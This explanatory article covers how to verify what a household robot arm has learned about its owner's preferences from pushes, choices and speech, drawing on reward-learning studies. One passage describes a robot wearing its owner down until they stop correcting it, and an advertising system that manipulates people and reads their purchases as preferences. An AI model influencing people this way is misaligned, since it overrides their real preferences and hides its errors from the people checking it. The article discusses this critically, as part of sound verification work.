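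The owner's own behaviour is plentiful and easy to record. Much of it also predates the robot, so the robot cannot have influenced it. But it reflects the owner's body as well as their tastes. This owner carries mugs high because their hand might slip, whereas the robot has a steadier grip. The driving-style study also found that people generally preferred a more defensive style than their own. Copying the owner makes more sense where only the end result matters, such as which shelf the mugs go on.

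When an owner chooses between two carries they have just watched, the choice is at least about the robot's movement. But there are several ways to experience the options. de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, had 31 people judge the same 25 pairs of robot paths three times: in virtual reality, on a screen from above, and on a screen from a bystander's viewpoint. Between any two displays, people gave the same answer for only 67% to 69% of the pairs. When their answers on a screen differed from those in virtual reality, they tended to choose shorter, straighter paths on the screen and let the robot pass closer to the person.

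Ordinary inconsistency could explain much of this, because nobody judged the same pair twice in the same display. Someone who picks their preferred path 80% of the time will make the same choice twice 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), whatever the display. Still, a technician who wants to know how the owner likes the arm to move in the kitchen should show the owner the arm moving there.

Living with the result can teach the owner things that no demonstration shows, such as the nuisance of moving papers. For this reason, Beshears and colleagues argue for giving more weight to experienced people's choices. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each time they pay a fee, their chance of paying it again the next month falls by a third. Their early behaviour mostly reflects mistakes they later learn to avoid.

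First-week behaviour was also a poor guide to later preferences in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026). Six blind people used a guide robot in a museum in three sessions over three weeks. When visitors blocked the way, participants could ask them to move or press a button to have the robot ask. One man at first did all the asking himself, saying he had always wanted to do the same things as sighted people. In the second week he began using the button, because his voice often didn't carry over the noise. Participants' preference ratings for having the robot ask rose over the three weeks, although some had relied on it from the start. The group was very small. The man's explanation suggests that both his circumstances and his opinion changed after the first week.

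The third standard is slow, though, and people can put up with something without endorsing it. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies where 25% to 43% of employees had joined the retirement plan six months after being hired if they had to opt in, and 86% to 96% if the company enrolled them automatically. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* asks what people prefer in such cases, and the same question applies to an owner who has kept the factory setting for a month. One remedy is a choice with no default, which economists call an active decision. The technician could set the arm to wait until the owner chooses a way of carrying.

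For movement, the second standard is usually the best to test against. The third can confirm the result later, and the owner's habits can suggest questions to ask. When the three disagree, the technician can borrow a rule that Beshears and colleagues propose for governments, which is to steer people only when different measures of their interests agree, and otherwise not to intervene. For the mug, not intervening would mean letting the owner set the height for each trip.

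### Why watching for longer is not enough

A technician might hope to avoid this choice by recording the owner until the preference becomes obvious. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this cannot work without some assumption about how rationally the owner acts. Their argument has three premises:

- A person's behaviour comes from a reward function and a planner, which is their word for whatever turns wants into actions, including every bias and mistake.
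- The observer sees only behaviour. To be generous, the argument lets the observer know exactly what the person would do in every situation.
- The observer assumes nothing about the planner.

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some possible planner would produce exactly the owner's actions regardless of what the owner wants. Such a planner is absurd, but the behaviour alone does not rule it out.

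In the noisy choice model, opposite preferences can lead to the same predicted choices. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the detour around the laptop scores 0.5 more than the direct route. If β, the multiplier for how decisive people are, is 1, the model predicts that the owner picks the detour 62% of the time. With weights of −1, −2 and −3, the detour scores 0.5 less. But if β is also −1, which describes a person who tends to pick what they like less, the two minus signs cancel and the model still predicts 62%. The same happens for every other pair of routes. Similarly, each push away from the laptop fits an owner who wants the mug kept clear of it just as well as one who wants the mug over the laptop and reliably pushes the wrong way.

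The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost no complexity, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though without a full proof, that some absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one, because a realistic account of a person has to include all their biases. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, points out that when two scientific theories make identical predictions, either will do in practice. But it matters which preferences the robot adopts, because with the reversed weights it would carry coffee over the laptop.

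Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the problem hopeless. The modest assumption that β is positive, meaning that people pick what they like more often than not, is enough to rule out the perverse owner. They call assumptions of this kind normative, because observation alone cannot establish them, and note that people routinely make them about one another.

A more realistic ambiguity is that the owner who carries mugs high may like them high, or may like them low but overestimate the risk of a spill. In the paper's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help show which she wants. Similarly, the robot's steady grip removes most of the danger of a spill, and the owner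 then switches to the low carry, which suggests that fear of a spill was the reason for the high carry. This inference still assumes that the owner trusts the grip.

Even if we assume that people choose almost perfectly, their behaviour doesn't fully determine their rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why by counting. If a person can make three moves in each of ten situations, there are 30 rewards to find. But the probabilities of the three moves in each situation must add up to 100%, so behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers, and assumptions have to supply the other ten. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the part that behaviour can't reveal as, roughly, a bonus that the person gains on entering a situation and gives back on leaving it, which changes no choice. Restricting the mug robot to three features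 removes most of this ambiguity, but that restriction is itself an assumption about what the owner cares about.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

The discussion so far has assumed that the owner already has a preference for the technician to find. On another view, people often construct a preference when asked, and the way the question is asked helps determine the answer. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, gives the example of a prizewinner who can take €100 or a 50–50 chance of €250 or nothing. Someone who thinks of both prizes as gains may be drawn to the gamble, while someone who thinks of the €100 as already theirs may refuse to risk it. Sugden argues that it is a mistake to ask which answer is the true preference and which is the bias. The standard theory of rational choice requires a person's choices to be consistent, but it gives no way to tell which of two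 inconsistent choices is wrong.

A technician could produce the same effect by asking "Would you like the robot to carry the mug lower?" one day and "Would you give up the low carry to have it higher?" the next. *Trust me; I know what I am doing*, which studied decisions about health and money, reports that such reversals are frequent, especially in unfamiliar domains. Medical students showed fewer of them in decisions about health. Most owners are very unfamiliar with robot arms, so their answers may be prone to such reversals.

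In contrast, *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* reports stable choices between combinations of milkshakes under constant test conditions. But this result fits both views, since a person might construct the same preference each time the conditions are the same.

If the owner is constructing preferences, "correct" can still mean one of three things. The robot may predict what the owner chooses under stated conditions, including the wording of the question. It may instead match only the choices that stay the same when the question is reworded, in which case the technician should treat the rest as open and not count mismatches there as failures. Or it may do what Sugden calls regularisation, which means building a consistent ranking that broadly follows the person's choices and admitting that someone decided to make it consistent. Any robot that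 uses a weighted sum regularises to some extent, because the sum imposes a consistent ranking whether or not the owner has one.

### When the preference changes

A real preference can also change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which version of a person an AI system should serve when it can influence what the person becomes. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates being shown the first one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time, its total is +100 after three theories, so it has an incentive to convert him.

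Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which version of a person's preferences counts and find a flaw in each. Serving only the initial preferences can keep people from outgrowing them. Serving only the final ones lets the system influence people freely, because their earlier objections don't count. Their most cautious proposal allows only behaviour that every version of the person would accept over inaction, which leaves the system doing nothing in Bob's case.

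This is a problem for the third standard, since what the owner endorses after a month is a final preference. Beshears and colleagues trust later choices because people learn, but systems also influence people, which is why Carroll and colleagues distrust those choices. A verifier needs to know whether the owner has learned or been influenced. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) suggests considering people's preferences about how their preferences change. An owner might be glad to come to like the low carry after seeing that the robot never spills, but object to having been worn down into accepting it.

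A robot could make its own predictions come true by wearing the owner down. Suppose the robot has wrongly learned that the owner likes the low carry, and it stops for ten seconds after every push. The owner gets tired of waiting and stops pushing. From then on, the robot correctly predicts on every trip that the owner will accept the low carry. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if engineers train a robot to receive fewer pushes, the training can favour any behaviour that discourages them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same error in advertising, where a system shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products.

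A match reached this way is poor evidence because a wrong model would have matched too. Suppose that before any such influence, the right weights predict 80% of the owner's choices and the wrong ones predict 50%. Each correct prediction then multiplies the odds in favour of the right weights by 1.6. If the owner has learned to accept the robot's actions 95% of the time, whatever they are, both sets of weights predict 95% of the outcomes, and a correct prediction leaves the odds unchanged.

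How often household robots change people's preferences is unknown. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that the risk is high and warn that robots could make people more predictable to make their wants easier to anticipate. They cite evidence that people follow instructions more readily from a robot than from a tablet, and that people change their answers to match a group of robots. Those findings are about behaviour, and extending them to lasting preferences requires an inference from general psychology.

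Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence on a person's preferences by comparing them with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. A technician can't observe that alternative in a household, but can approximate it by recording some of the owner's choices before the robot starts adapting. Retesting the owner during use can then show that a preference has changed, and the owner can help explain why.

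### Two people and one table

Suppose the owner doesn't care how close the mug comes to the laptop and has a laptop weight of 0, while the owner's partner, who works at the laptop, has a weight of 4. The other two weights are 1 and 3 for both. On the clear table, the owner picks the detour 38% of the time and the partner 82%. If each answers half the questions and the robot doesn't record who answered, it sees the detour chosen 60% of the time. A single person with a laptop weight of 2 would choose it 62% of the time, so the robot can mistake two people who disagree for one person who is a little inconsistent.

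A weight of 2 is also the average of the two people's weights, but with it the robot follows a different person's preference on each table. On the clear table, it takes the detour, as the partner wants. On the cluttered table, where the detour tips the mug, it goes over the laptop, although the partner would still prefer the detour by 4.6 to 4.3. A check against the pooled choices could find almost no errors, even though a check against either person's choices would find some.

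*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a robot that keeps each person's arguments separate and weighs them. In one example, a caregiver wants the robot to repeat some tests because it sometimes measures inaccurately, but the person receiving care doesn't want to spend the time. The final strengths are 0.495 for repeating the tests and 0.505 for not repeating them, so the robot doesn't repeat them. A verifier could confirm that the robot weighed the arguments as its designers intended, but the outcome narrowly goes against the caregiver's wishes. Whether it counts as correct depends on whose decision it was, which the household has to settle.

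The verifier also needs to know whose preferences to count. *RobotValues* (2026), a set of test scenarios for household robots, includes everyone materially affected by the robot's immediate decision and leaves out people who merely live in the home. By that rule, the partner counts when the robot moves the mug past the laptop, but not when it chooses a cup for the owner's coffee.

### What to write down before testing

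The verifier should settle all of this in writing before the first test. For the mug, the record might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Whose preference? | The owner's, and separately the partner's for trips past the laptop |
| In which role? | The owner as the person drinking the coffee, not as a host serving guests |
| In which situations? | A full mug and an open laptop, with the table both clear and cluttered |
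| At what time? | In the first week, before the robot adapts, and again after a month |
| By which standard? | A choice between two carries just performed in the kitchen, with no default |
| How much regret is tolerable? | At most 0.5 on any trip, and no liquid on the laptop |

The last entry needs the most thought. At a β of 1, a regret of 0.5 means that the owner would pick the better option only 62% of the time, so the robot may make mistakes that the owner would often make too. The verifier can then work out how large the regret could be, given what is still unknown. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend planning for the worst case among the preferences that fit the feedback. If the owner's laptop weight could be anything from 2 to 5, then on the cluttered table the direct route has a regret of up to 0.8 and the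 detour up to 0.7. Both exceed the limit, so the technician needs more answers from the owner before approving either route.

Spills and injuries need separate limits, because regret can be small even when a mistake would do a lot of damage. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that a preference can also govern how much force a robot applies, so a wrong one can be a safety problem. It describes a humanoid that follows movement commands while yielding to outside forces. A force of 5 newtons is gentle enough for it to hold a balloon, while 15 newtons is for firmer support. The verifier should set the maximum force separately, and no preference the robot learns should be able to raise it.

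## Learning from pushes and pulls

After settling what counts as correct, the verifier next examines how the robot got its weights. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for learning them from physical corrections, and a lot of later work builds on it. Losey and colleagues later described the method in full.

Before the work of Bajcsy and colleagues, robot arms that people could safely push mostly used impedance control, in which the arm behaves as if springs tied it to its planned path. It gives way under a push and returns to the path when the person lets go. An owner who wants a mug carried lower has to hold the arm down all the way across the table, and again on the next trip. Bajcsy and colleagues instead had the robot learn from the push, assuming that people push a robot on purpose because it is doing something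 wrong.

### From one push to new weights

Suppose the arm carries the mug too high and the owner presses down on it halfway across the table. The robot's sensors register a force at one moment, but the robot has to work out what the owner wanted for the whole trip. To do this, it bends its planned path. The point where the push landed moves in the direction of the push, neighbouring points follow, and both ends stay where they were. The robot takes the result as the intended trajectory, assuming that the owner wanted this particular bend, which nobody has observed. A designer chooses how far a given force bends the path and how the bend spreads. The 2017 paper describes a bend based on acceleration, and the 2021 paper describes one based on velocity.

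The robot then computes the features of both trajectories and subtracts one set from the other. Here it assumes that its features cover what the owner cares about (the next section deals with the case where they don't). It also assumes that the intended trajectory is better than the planned one by the owner's true weights. The owner need not have found the best possible path. In the model, people are more likely to make a correction if it improves the score a lot and takes little effort:

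P(intended trajectory) ∝ exp(R(intended) − λ × (size of the bend)²)

The constant λ sets how much people dislike effort. The noisy choice model applies here again, except that the person chooses among all possible paths instead of two.

Now the weights move:

new w = old w + a × (features of intended − features of planned)

If a feature is higher on the intended trajectory, its weight goes up. The rule looks like common sense, but Losey and colleagues derive it by asking which weights make all the pushes so far most probable, given that the owner's weights are probably not far from the starting weights w₀. That means maximising

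w · (sum of all feature changes) − (1/2a) × |w − w₀|²

and the maximum is at w = w₀ + a × (sum of all feature changes). The derivation assumes that the owner's preference stays the same throughout and that each push is independent of the others once the weights are known. It also approximates the comparison with all other possible paths by looking only at paths near the planned one. The step size a is the designer's guess about how far the factory weights are likely to be from the owner's, so it says nothing about the owner.

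Finally, the robot searches for the best trajectory under the new weights and follows it for the rest of the trip. When planning, it treats its current estimate of the weights as certain, so it never takes a path just to learn more about what the owner likes. It also replans from the start of the trip, not from where the owner has moved it. The arm therefore keeps pulling gently towards its plan, and owners can feel whether they need to push again.

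With this method, the weights change only while the owner is pushing, so they tend to stop at the first value that makes the robot's behaviour tolerable. The earlier robot left the factory with weights of 1, 0 and 3 and went straight over the laptop. Suppose each push raises the distance from the laptop by 0.5 and the robot updates only that weight, with a step size of 0.5. Each push then adds 0.25 to the weight. The robot chooses the detour once the laptop weight passes 1, so after five pushes the weight is 1.25, the arm goes round, and the owner stops pushing. The owner's true weight could still be 5, as in the earlier example, in which case the robot would go over the laptop on the cluttered table against the owner's wishes.

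### When a push changes more than the owner meant

A robot arm has many joints, so few people can push it precisely enough to change only one feature. Suppose a different robot starts with weights of 0, 0 and 1, so its only objective is to keep the mug upright. The owner presses the arm down to bring the mug closer to the table, but the push also moves the mug slightly away from the laptop and tips it a little. The step size is again 0.5.

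| | F1, closeness to table | F2, distance from laptop | F3, uprightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in features | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| New weights, updating everything | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| New weights, updating the most changed feature | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

Updating everything, which Losey and colleagues call the all-at-once rule, lowers the uprightness weight by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the robot wrongly learns to put less weight on avoiding spills. The error from one push is small, but it can build up. If five pushes all had the same effect, the weights would be 1.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The robot would then give up as much as 0.30 of uprightness to bring the mug 0.1 closer to the table. If only the table weight were updated, it would give up at most 0.15.

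The alternative, the one-at-a-time rule, treats each push as an attempt to change a single feature, the one that changed most. Different pushes can still change different features. Strictly, the robot should work out how the best path would change if each weight changed, and pick the weight that best explains the push. That calculation is too slow to run during a push, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. They also scale the features to be equally sensitive, because otherwise the robot would keep choosing whichever feature had the largest numbers.

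The one-at-a-time rule fails when the owner intends two corrections at once. If the owner deliberately lowers the mug by 0.6 and moves it 0.5 further from the laptop, the robot learns nothing about the laptop. The rule also fails when an accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the owner lowers the mug by 0.2 but accidentally twists it by 0.3, the weights become 0, 0 and 0.85, so the robot learns only the mistake. Updating all the weights would at least have given 0.10, 0 and 0.85.

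The two rules performed identically when the simulated person pushed perfectly. Losey and colleagues then simulated someone who tended to pull the arm towards their own body while trying to lower the cup. This person had to correct the one-at-a-time robot in 3.56 time steps on average and the all-at-once robot in 5.24, because they had to undo what they had accidentally taught the all-at-once robot.

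### The user studies behind the two rules

In the first study, described earlier, ten people corrected a robot arm towards behaviour the researchers had chosen. Each person did every task twice with a learning robot and twice with one that used impedance control. People pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time, and it followed the desired path more closely (p < 0.0001 for each). On seven-point scales, they rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding how they wanted the task done and the other robot 1.7.

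However, participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. They rated how easy it was to anticipate the robot's responses at 4.7 for the learning robot and 4.9 for the one that learned nothing. One participant said that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode". So an owner can feel that a robot understands them without being able to predict what it will do.

This study could not have detected accidental learning, because the robot had only one weight to learn in each task. Losey and colleagues compared the two rules in a second study with twelve people and a robot that could adjust both the cup's angle and its height above the table. In one task only the height was wrong, and in the other both were. Participants knew which rule the robot was using, but nobody told them how to push.

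| Measure | Only the height wrong | Height and angle both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Cup angle on the learned path | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Height on the learned path | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |

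The one-at-a-time rule protected the angle when it was already right, but it made the height harder to fix, possibly because the robot learned nothing about height from any push that changed something else more. Participants thought they had less to undo with the one-at-a-time robot. But they pushed both robots for about as long and as hard, and rated themselves about equally successful at teaching each.

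Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, are too few to settle which rule a household robot should use. But the results help a verifier who knows the robot's rule decide which weights to check. These are the weights the owner didn't mean to change if the robot uses the all-at-once rule, and the weights that may have changed too little if it uses the one-at-a-time rule.

### Pushes that only make sense together

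Both rules treat each push as a separate piece of evidence, which can mislead the robot when the owner needs several pushes to fix one problem. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. A person could move only one arm at a time, so pushing one arm towards the correct side squeezed or stretched the bag, and a push on the other arm restored its shape. Taken alone, the first push suggests that the person doesn't mind a crushed bag.

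Their method scores the whole sequence instead. For each candidate set of weights, it adds up the scores of the trajectories after every push, counting recent ones more heavily, and subtracts the effort. It then compares the total with the best total that anyone with those weights could have achieved in the same number of pushes. Computing this best total is slow, so the robot does it in advance.

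Nine people each corrected the two arms on five occasions, and the robot had to identify the right weights from three candidates. It succeeded 82% of the time when it considered the sequence of pushes and 53% when it considered only the final trajectory. When it treated the pushes as independent, it succeeded 31% of the time, no better than the 33% expected from guessing.

A single arm carrying a mug is an easier case than two robots. When 15 people steered simulated robots on a web page, using only the final trajectory worked about as well as using the sequence of corrections for one robot, but much worse for two. Even with one arm, an owner may tip the mug to get it past a lamp and then level it again. Logging these as two separate preferences would misrepresent why the owner made each push.

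### Adding words to a push

The owner could simply say what a push is for. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *QuickLAP*, combine the two kinds of evidence. A language model reads what the person said, along with the feature changes caused by the push. It estimates which features the person was talking about, how far each weight should shift, and how confident it is. The robot then updates each weight separately:

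new w = old w + (v × feature change + s) / (p × v + 1)

Here s is the shift the language model suggests, v is the model's uncertainty about that shift, and p is how strongly the robot favors the old weight. The robot sets p low for features the person was talking about and high for the rest.

Suppose the owner makes the same downward push as before and says "lower". Let p be 2 for closeness to the table and 200 for the other two features, with v at 1 and a suggested shift of 0.4 for the table. The table weight becomes (0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.33. The uprightness weight falls by only 0.2 / 201, or about 0.001, so the accidental tilt has almost no effect on it. If the owner mumbles and v is very large, the table weight becomes 0.6 / 2 = 0.30, the same as from the push alone. If the owner says "lower, and further from my laptop", the table and laptop weights can both change freely, which the one-at-a-time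 rule would not allow.

Fifteen non-experts tried the system with a steering wheel in a driving simulator. The average error in the learned weights was 0.58 with pushes alone, 0.57 when only the language model's suggestion changed the weights, and 0.46 with pushes and speech together, about a fifth lower than with pushes alone. Errors had often fallen by more than half in simulated driving, where the utterances matched the robot's features neatly. Real people said things like "move to the right lane", which did not correspond to any one feature. One told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it, and the system avoided learning the wrong lesson. Abi Nader and colleagues did not measure how reliably it handles such contradictions.

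Speech can make a robot worse at learning a tacit preference. The owner in the earlier example says the arm is too fast, but every push steers it away from the laptop. If the language model treats the owner's words as accurate, the robot barely changes the laptop weight. A push that moves the mug 0.5 further from the laptop then adds about 0.0025 to that weight instead of 0.25. The language model also receives the features the push changed, so it may detect the mismatch, but nobody has tested it on people who misdescribe what they want. A verifier can at least recompute the weights without the speech. If the result is very different, the words either clarified the pushes or hid a preference the pushes expressed, and the owner's choices between actual movements can help show which.

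### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

When a person drags the arm away from the laptop, the arm also moves away from the apple beside it, takes a longer path and changes posture, so the drag alone does not show which change the person wanted. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) instead has the robot repeat exactly the same movement while the person rearranges the objects around it until the movement is acceptable. Because the movement stays the same, the improvement must come from the object that moved.

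The researchers tested the idea on a simulated table with a cup next to a laptop, where the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. When the corrections changed the robot's path, all of their models learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the corrections moved the laptop instead, one model came close to learning the correct preference, while two others learned to avoid too wide an area. These two did better in a separate test, in which the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. They learned almost perfectly that a closed cup was harmless.

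Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study, so it is unknown whether owners would find correcting a robot this way natural. But using the method as a check requires no new software. The technician can have the arm repeat the direct route, first with the laptop moved away and then with only the apple moved away, and see which change satisfies the owner.

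The researchers also suggest, but have not tested, that rearranging objects could show how strong a preference is. Suppose the other two weights are 1 and 3, and the owner slides the laptop away until they would no longer bother with the detour. This raises the direct route's distance feature from 0.2 to 0.45, while the detour's stays at 0.7. If the two routes now score the same, the laptop weight is 0.5 / (0.7 − 0.45) = 2. Pushes that stop once the robot behaves tolerably do not give such a figure.

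### Which parts of a push are consistent

When a person repeats a correction, some parts of it may stay the same and others may vary. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, measured this on a two-armed robot plugging in a phone charger. The operator's corrections varied about three times as much in the least consistent of the corrected arm's seven joints as in the most consistent one.

Zhao and colleagues' system learns how much corrections vary in each dimension of movement. It keeps the robot close to the person's correction where corrections are consistent and gives it more freedom where they vary. On a second task, hanging up a snack packet, the robot's success rate rose from 0% before training to 85%, and a version that treated all dimensions alike did far worse. The corrections came from operators fixing errors in tasks with a clear right answer, rather than from owners expressing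 a taste, and the figure for the joints comes from one task. The estimates were also less reliable where there were few corrections, as is usual in a home.

A technician can make the same comparison with features instead of joints. Suppose the owner has pushed the mug robot four times at the corner of the laptop:

| Push | F1, closeness to table | F2, distance from laptop | F3, uprightness |
|---|---|---|---|
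| 1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The owner consistently moves the mug away from the laptop. The other changes look accidental and cancel out, so even the all-at-once rule ends up changing only the laptop weight, by 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0.

But accidents can also be consistent. If the owner's wrist always turns the same way when they press down, every push tips the mug by about the same amount, and neither averaging the pushes nor checking their standard deviation will reveal the mistake. The simulated person who kept pulling the arm towards their own body had this problem. The technician could ask the owner to make the correction with the other hand or from the other side of the table, which will probably change an accidental tilt but should not change an intended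 one.

### When people step in

A robot may be able to learn from when people intervene, as well as from how they change its movement. If the owner lets the arm lift the mug and cross half the table before pushing the arm, something about the second half of the movement was probably worse than the first. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested this idea on 876 corrections by 120 people who had supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects.

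They turned each correction into pairs of behaviours in which one is better than the other. After the intervention, the corrected path is better than the path the robot had planned. The researchers made this comparison both for whole paths and at 30 matching points along them. Before the intervention, there was no second path to compare, so they needed a hypothesis about how the person's opinion of the robot changed over time. They tried two:

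- **Steady decline.** The robot's behaviour gets worse from each moment to the next, until the person has had enough.
- **Peak and drop.** The behaviour improves up to some point and then gets worse until the person intervenes. The moment of the peak is unknown, so the model estimates it along with the scores.

Suppose the owner pushes the mug robot at the sixth second, and we compare each second with the next, which gives five pairs. The steady decline hypothesis ranks the earlier second higher in every pair. The peak and drop hypothesis, with a peak at second 4, gives the same ranking for the last two pairs and the opposite ranking for the first three. The two hypotheses therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the owner liked the way the robot lifted the mug.

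The researchers trained a neural network on these pairs to score the robot's behaviour at each moment. Nobody can observe the participants' true preferences, so the researchers checked the network's scores with two proxy tests that have observable answers.

In the first proxy test, goal inference, the model had to work out where the person wanted the object to go, from a grid of possible places one centimetre apart. In the second, correction forecasting, it had to predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. The table gives the average errors from the runs the researchers used to choose their settings. The goal error measures how far the model's estimate of the likely places is from the right one.

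| Pairs used for training | Goal error | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected against planned path, as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| Corrected against planned path, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Before the intervention, steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Before the intervention, peak and drop | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

How people corrected the robot better predicted where they wanted the object, while the moments leading up to the correction better predicted when they would step in. A combined model, with one network for each kind of evidence, did well on both tests, but not significantly better than the best single model on either. Steady decline did better than peak and drop on both tests. Comparing neighbouring moments also worked better than comparing every earlier moment with every later one, so an intervention seems to give more information about small changes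 in the robot's behaviour than about the whole trip.

Two further checks make the result more convincing. When the researchers shuffled the scores within each sequence, forecasts got worse for five of the six models they compared, so the order of events carried information. The combined model also did about as well on people whose corrections it had never seen.

That last result is mixed for a household robot, because a model that works equally well on strangers has probably learned what most people dislike, such as an arm heading the wrong way, while the verifier wants to check the owner's particular tastes. The forecasting test also included only trips on which somebody stepped in, so it shows that the model can estimate when a correction will come if there is one, but not that it can predict whether the owner will correct the robot at all. The model predicted better when it assumed a steady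 decline, but this does not prove that people's opinions fall that way.

At home, other things also affect when an owner corrects the robot. The owner may have been at the sink when the arm first went wrong, or may have waited to see whether it would correct itself. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned scores to control a robot, so nobody knows whether doing so would reduce the corrections an owner has to make. For now, a technician can use the timing to help choose which stretch of movement to replay for the owner.

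### What to keep in a correction log

A verifier can tell from a good log that the owner objected to a specific movement at a specific place, and in which direction the owner changed it. With enough pushes, the verifier can also tell whether the objection recurs and whether the same feature changes each time. If the log shows the owner pressing the mug down on one trip and leveling it on the next, the second push may be correcting what the robot wrongly learned from the first, so the verifier should not count it as a new preference.

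The log is not enough to determine how much a feature matters beyond the point where the owner stopped pushing, or whether the owner intended a consistent side effect. Trips without a push are even harder to interpret, and a later section discusses whether they count as approval.

Many robots could keep only their latest weights, which would make any of this impossible to check. The verifier should ask for the following records:

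| Record | What it lets the verifier do |
|---|---|
| The planned path just before each push, and the force over time | Reconstruct the intended trajectory |
| The starting weights, the step size and the settings for the bend | Separate the owner's influence from the designer's |
| The weights after every push | Find weights that drifted or that later pushes reversed |
| The movement in the seconds before each push | Look for the start of the problem |
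| The position and state of nearby objects, such as whether the mug was full | Spot an apple that was always beside the laptop |
| Who pushed, and anything they said | Keep the owner's and partner's preferences apart, and compare words with pushes |
| Trips without a push, and whether anyone was watching | Work out how often the owner objects when they could have |

With these records, the technician can replay the same pushes through both update rules, varying the step size and the bend, and see how each version of the robot would behave on the clear and cluttered tables. If every version takes the detour on the clear table, that behaviour does not depend on the designer's choices. If the versions take different routes on the cluttered table, the pushes are not enough to tell which one the owner prefers, and the technician should show the owner both.

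## Finding preferences the robot cannot represent or was never shown

Replaying a correction log helps only if the owner's corrections were about something the robot can measure. Suppose the robot is carrying a mug and the owner pushes it down because it blocks their view of the television. The robot has no feature for the view, so it attributes the push to a preference for keeping mugs close to the table and increases the weight on that feature. It then carries mugs low at breakfast too, when the television is off.

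Or suppose the owner guides the arm through four trips, and the mug passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot gives that distance a weight near zero. This is right if the owner doesn't mind how close the mug comes, but wrong if they were too busy keeping it level to think about the laptop. The feature is underspecified because the robot can represent it but has little evidence about it.

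A verifier cannot see either fault in the weights, because the table's weight and the laptop's zero both look ordinary. But the verifier needs to know which fault they are dealing with, because the television needs a new feature and the laptop needs more evidence.

### Pushes that no weights explain

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) proposed that a robot should estimate how well any of its available weights could explain what a person does. The robot does this by estimating β, the multiplier for how decisive people's choices are, which designers usually fix in advance. A low estimate suggests that the person cares about something the robot's features don't represent.

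For a push, the robot compares the owner's effort with the least effort that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

β = k / [2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²)]

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push with the same effect on the features, k is the number of directions in which a person can push, and λ is the constant for how much people dislike effort. An owner who wastes little effort gets a high β.

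Suppose the robot's only feature is closeness to the table, sideways pushes don't affect that feature, k is 2 and λ is 1. If the owner presses down with a force of 3 and drifts sideways with a force of 0.5, then |u|² is 9.25, |u*|² is 9, and β is 2 / (2 × 0.25) = 4. If the sideways force is 4 instead, |u|² is 25 and β is 2 / (2 × 16), or about 0.06. In this second case, the owner was probably trying to move the mug sideways for a reason the robot can't represent.

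The robot then scales down the usual weight update:

new w = old w + a × q × (features of intended − features of planned)

The new term q is the estimated probability that the push was about a feature the robot knows. If a push raises closeness to the table by 0.6 and the step size is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.30 when q is 1 but only by 0.03 when q is 0.1.

To convert β into q, the researchers needed pushes whose purpose they knew. They asked 12 people to correct one specified aspect of a movement, then calculated β for a robot with the matching feature and for one without it. β was close to zero without the feature and significantly higher with it. A manufacturer would have to repeat this calibration, which the researchers could not automate.

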